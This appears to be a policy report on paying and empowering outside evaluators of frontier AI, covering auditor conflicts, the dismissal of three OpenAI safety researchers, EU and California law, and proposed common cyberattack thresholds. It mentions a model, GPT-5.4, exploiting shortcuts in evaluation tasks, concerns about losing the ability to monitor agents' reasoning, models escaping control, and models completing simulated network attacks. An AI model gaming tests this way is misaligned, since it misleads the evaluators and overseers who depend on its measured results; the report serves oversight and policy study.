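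An auditor's size alone does little to protect its independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), who argue for a different system in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the case of Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives tilted findings towards what managers wanted. Together with the Gujarat case, where auditors paid by the plants reported false readings, this is fairly good evidence that payment by the audited company is a danger in general, but there is still only an argument that it is a danger for AI evaluators in particular.

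Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they could drop one that publishes bad news. OpenAI has also called its agreements a first phase, so it can read the early reports before deciding whom to invite back. But METR reported publicly on the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI still included it among the four assessors in November, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

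Koivula and Tlaie list two further risks. Evaluators recruited from AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and evaluators may go easy on a company they hope to join. Koivula and Tlaie give no example of either in AI evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

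A developer may also want to buy the evaluator itself. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an evaluator's owners hope for such an offer later, a waiting period for individual employees won't remove the conflict of interest. Developers, for their part, worry that an evaluator's employees who have seen their methods could take them to a competitor.

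### Few people and little time

The evidence that evaluators are short of people and time is much firmer. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

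They had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. They still learned a great deal, but working this way makes it easier to confirm one problem than to rule out others.

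Human checking can change a result considerably. METR first estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, at about 13 hours. Staff then reviewed the successful attempts, found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

More testing can also reveal more ability. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI sensibly concludes that such a score describes what a model did within a given budget, not the most it can do. SecureBio had four working days for testing before Astra's release. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are therefore an improvement, but they fall during development, and the reported terms don't guarantee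 evaluators a minimum period with the finished model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI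 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three allegedly shared confidential information with such an organisation.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that working closely with outsiders could get them fired, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

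Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has published neither the policy breaches nor the evidence for them. If the researchers did pass on secrets, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Employees who can't tell which conversations with METR led to the dismissals will probably avoid even some that OpenAI's rules allow.

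OpenAI's list of approved employees could help with this, since people on it know that they may talk. It does less for an employee with a concern that managers would rather keep quiet, because if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's general permission to talk, with a few excluded subjects, is better suited to an employee with such a concern, as long as staff believe it.

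### Levels of assurance and other ways to pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more general system months before any of these agreements. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

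AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on trust and looks at the risks of the company as a whole. Auditors at AAL-3 would make still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials.

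On this scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2, since its work covers company practices as well as models. Apollo has unusually deep access to some material, but it has to take more on trust because OpenAI selects the staff and can withhold documents. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria. At OpenAI, METR can do this only within a single training run.

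The levels describe how sure an auditor can be and don't set a standard for how safe a system has to be. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, but someone would still have to decide whether 80% is enough.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose all financial ties and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States.

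Koivula and Tlaie outlined an alternative in 2025. AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Gujarat's reformed audits worked similarly. Two of the largest contributors could together provide about $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its exceptional six months, so money need not be the obstacle. But contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, and a company could respond to an awkward assessor by leaving the fund. The fund also couldn't make a developer open its systems to the assessors the fund chose.

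In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it remains valid and lapse automatically when they no longer apply, for instance because the developer has changed the model. This could make a threshold easier to enforce. If a release required a valid finding, a developer with an outdated one would have to wait, and the evaluator wouldn't need to oppose the release at the last minute.

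## Laws and codes that could hold a threshold in place

METR can criticise Anthropic from inside the company, but it can't stop a release. A law could let an outside evaluator's finding stop one, and could keep a developer from rewriting a threshold just before a launch. So far, though, European and American lawmakers have mostly let developers write their own thresholds and regulated how developers publish, follow and revise them.

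### Tiers set in advance under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who drafted it call it voluntary in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

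A developer that signs must define measurable risk tiers, which are staged thresholds based on what a model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it critical that developers define the tiers beforehand, because they then can't adjust their tolerance for risk when deciding whether to release a model. The developer compares its model with the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the commitment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that decision governs development and use as well as sale, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

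The developer still chooses how much risk to accept. It can also revise its tiers if it records how and why, so the Code prevents undocumented changes better than late ones. If a model reaches a tier a month before launch, the developer can publish a higher tier, explain why, and release the model under it. The Commission could object that the reasons are poor, but that is harder to prove than a breach of a limit. The developer would gain much less from a late change if each looser tier applied only to models that began training after the tier was published.

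The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process or the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The second exception could matter a lot while a few small organisations do most of this work.

Evaluators must get "appropriate" access, which under the Code may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't explain what these terms mean in practice. They propose three levels:

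- At the first level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and they get very little information about it.
- At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words, and learn a good deal about how the developer trained and tested it.
- At the third, they can examine all of its internal workings, retrain it for their tests and see comprehensive information about it.

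Charnock and colleagues match the first level to "best practice", which would let a developer satisfy the Code with the most limited access on the list. They suggest the third level when a release depends on the evaluation, as it would under a pass threshold. More access should reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. The Act lets it demand information, have a model evaluated, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than any AI evaluator's. But to use them over a badly chosen tier, the Commission would have to show that the developer's own standard fell short of the Act's requirements, and the Act sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model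 may be.

### California enforces the developer's own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and decides when to make changes. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, only to disclose how far evaluators were involved when they release a model.

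The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. These figures specify how severe an incident must be but give no maximum probability, so they aren't a pass threshold. A developer that puts the chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 still has to decide for itself whether that is low enough.

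California's main contribution is to make a developer's promises enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework. A court could now settle a dispute like the one between OpenAI and its critics over whether its framework required more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the amount is small for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns more than $1 million an hour, and its maximum EU fine would be about $300 million. A few weeks' delay to a major launch could easily cost such a company more than California's penalty.

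The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, and a cautious company lawyer would probably recommend it. The Attorney General can prove with one good test that a developer broke a promise to block 95% of dangerous requests, but would have to argue about what is sufficient if the developer had promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A developer can change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a developer release a model before publishing the justification. For example, it could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, which might alert a careful reader. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change took effect would give outsiders time to object.

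The duty to justify changes is only useful if someone enforces it. The law had been in force for almost six months when xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonest answers in June 2026. If the law covered xAI and the change was material, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no changelog or announcement, though xAI may have published a justification somewhere Zhu didn't look.

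A developer may not punish employees who deal with the most serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to private evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on other laws. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this gap matters, whatever the three researchers did.

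### Auditors without a pass mark

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. The first, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status called "independent verification organization". By January 2028 a state agency must set out how auditors qualify for the status and how they can lose it, for example through conflicts of interest or false statements. Applicants propose their own tests and metrics. A company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

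No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and one that does could choose the auditor whose metrics suited it best. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognised standards counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case. The ban on payment by results is sensible but wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors also wanted plants to hire them again.

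The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe an earlier version of the bill that went further. The Attorney General would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. Those bodies would have withdrawn certification from models that no longer met their requirements. If a developer's model was certified when someone suffered injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

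That draft would have let someone other than the developer set a pass threshold, with consequences for falling below it. It might also have led certifiers to compete for customers by being lenient, and given developers legal protection for passing an easy test. A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a state commission and would have required some audits to test systems against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither the certificates nor the commission.

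Under the second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone carrying out certain AI audits after January 2029 must first register with the state. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not apply to an evaluator that only tests a model for dangerous abilities. The auditor must give the company a report on any deficiencies, any important gaps in the auditor's access, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The law doesn't require anyone to publish this report.

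Lawmakers relaxed this bill too before it took effect. An earlier draft would have started registration in January 2027, but the final law delays it by two years, much as the car standards were postponed. The draft also would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

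| | Who sets the threshold | Who can change it | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer, in advance | Developer, with a changelog | Developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the Commission supervises | Developer should not proceed; Commission can fine it or require withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer, with a public justification within 30 days | Developer; Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
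| California, SB 813 | No pass threshold; auditors propose metrics | Auditor, which must report its methods to the state each year | Approved auditor, if a company hires one | No automatic consequence for the developer |
| California, AB 1405 | No pass threshold | Not applicable | Registered auditor | No automatic consequence for the developer; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |

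Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the leading developers and whether it should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on both September laws, said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand evidence that an AI evaluator's need for access can affect what it is willing to say, but it is more direct than the comparisons with other industries.

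Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can show whether a developer followed its framework over the past year, but the developer may have released several models in that time. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also refers to outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. By early October it had some support from both parties, and Democrat Ted Lieu had recently called for a committee vote. Its effect on thresholds would depend heavily on how it treated state laws. Federal law can override California's SB 53, so Congress could replace it with a stricter or weaker national standard.

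### A common minimum for cyberattacks

None of these instruments sets the same threshold for every developer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They want each to be a minimum that outsiders can measure and that any developer may exceed.

The leading developers' cyber thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm the model could lead to, so a model could reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold, then dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy.

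Anterola and colleagues translate these standards into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the result without AI. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success does $1 million in damage, for a total of $500 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $1.2 billion, so AI has added $700 million.

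The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues set exposure at 1 for ordinary public access and at some fraction of 1 for restricted access. Exposure can exceed 1 if the weights are published, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. If a vetting scheme cut exposure to 0.1 in the example, the added harm would fall to $70 million. Gradual increases in access, like those OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Cyber, would show up in the estimate, because each new group of customers would raise it even if the model and the threshold stayed the same.

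An attack usually has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. If there are five stages, an attacker with an 80% chance at each completes the whole attack about 33% of the time, and one with a 90% chance at each completes it about 59% of the time. Because a modest improvement in skill can greatly increase the danger, Anterola and colleagues base their lowest threshold on whether a model can finish a whole attack, using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Reaching the threshold would trigger stronger safeguards but wouldn't by itself determine whether the developer could release the model.

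| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number of attempts, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. They don't want one lucky attempt to decide the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule would need a higher cut-off to prevent this, such as 2%, which GPT-5.5 would have narrowly exceeded.

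The number of attempts matters even more. A model that completes the attack in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all of 10 attempts, but only about an 8% chance of failing all of 50. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore argue for fewer attempts. A law that named the test but let the developer choose the number of attempts would let the developer largely decide how strict the threshold is.

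### Where the evidence runs out

The cyber threshold doesn't depend on the money estimates, which are very rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The researchers set most of the other inputs themselves, including how much each type of restricted access reduces exposure, and present them as illustrations.

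With these inputs, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of ordinary public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion. If everything else stays in proportion, the permitted exposure would be 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion, so a regulator could hardly defend one exact figure.

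The $1 billion figure comes from the California and New York laws, where it applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they compare it with a yearly total. A model could add $67 billion in small thefts without causing any incident large enough to count as a catastrophe under those laws.

For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number. Their method is still useful because it identifies which evidence is missing. A legislature that wrote a biological threshold into law now would be guessing, and developers would have good grounds to ask for changes later.

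For automated AI research, they propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, instead of estimating harm. They say such a threshold could cover the language that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use. But METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely depending on how it analysed the data, so a common threshold would have to specify the method and the baseline as well as the number.

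Outsiders could run the cyber test today, but nobody has the authority to impose a common threshold based on it. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. They see the EU Code or a successor to SB 53 as the most likely way to enforce one.

### What to write into law and what to leave open

The best argument for a legal threshold is that it applies to competitors too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say that their own safeguards achieve less if other developers don't match them, and two of them have used this to justify escape clauses. A common minimum would make those clauses largely unnecessary, at least for competitors the law covers. A legal threshold would also be slower to change, because a legislature has to debate and vote, while a developer can revise its own framework quickly. As Rogoff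 argued about central banks, delay alone can keep a commitment in place while there is a temptation to break it.

However, tests of AI quickly become too easy to be useful. Models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a measure for that reason. A law that had tied its strictest safeguards to a high Cybench score would now apply them to most leading models, whether or not those models were equally dangerous. Lawmakers would soon face pressure to change the law, and a justified correction could also become an opportunity to weaken the safeguards.

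Strict legal requirements can also make an evaluation worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Both could be right, because a law can force a developer to run a specified test but can't easily make the developer look for dangers that nobody has identified in advance.

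SB 53 offers a partial model for updating a number set in law. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, including the limit of 10²⁶ operations, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether outsiders could verify a new definition and whether a developer could tell before training that the definition would cover it. The department can't change the number, so a developer that wants a looser one has to persuade legislators in public.

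An annual review would be too slow for the tests themselves. In February 2026 the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed none of the simulated attacks, and by April newer models from both companies had succeeded. It would probably work better if a law fixed the required safeguards, the minimum testing conditions and the procedure for changing a threshold, and a public agency chose the tests. The agency could be allowed to tighten a threshold at once if it discovered a new danger, but required to wait six months before a looser one took effect. If it made a threshold too strict by mistake, developers could be held to it for up to six months after the agency approved a correction. That is a long delay in such a fast-moving industry, but it would keep the agency from relaxing a threshold for a model already waiting to launch.
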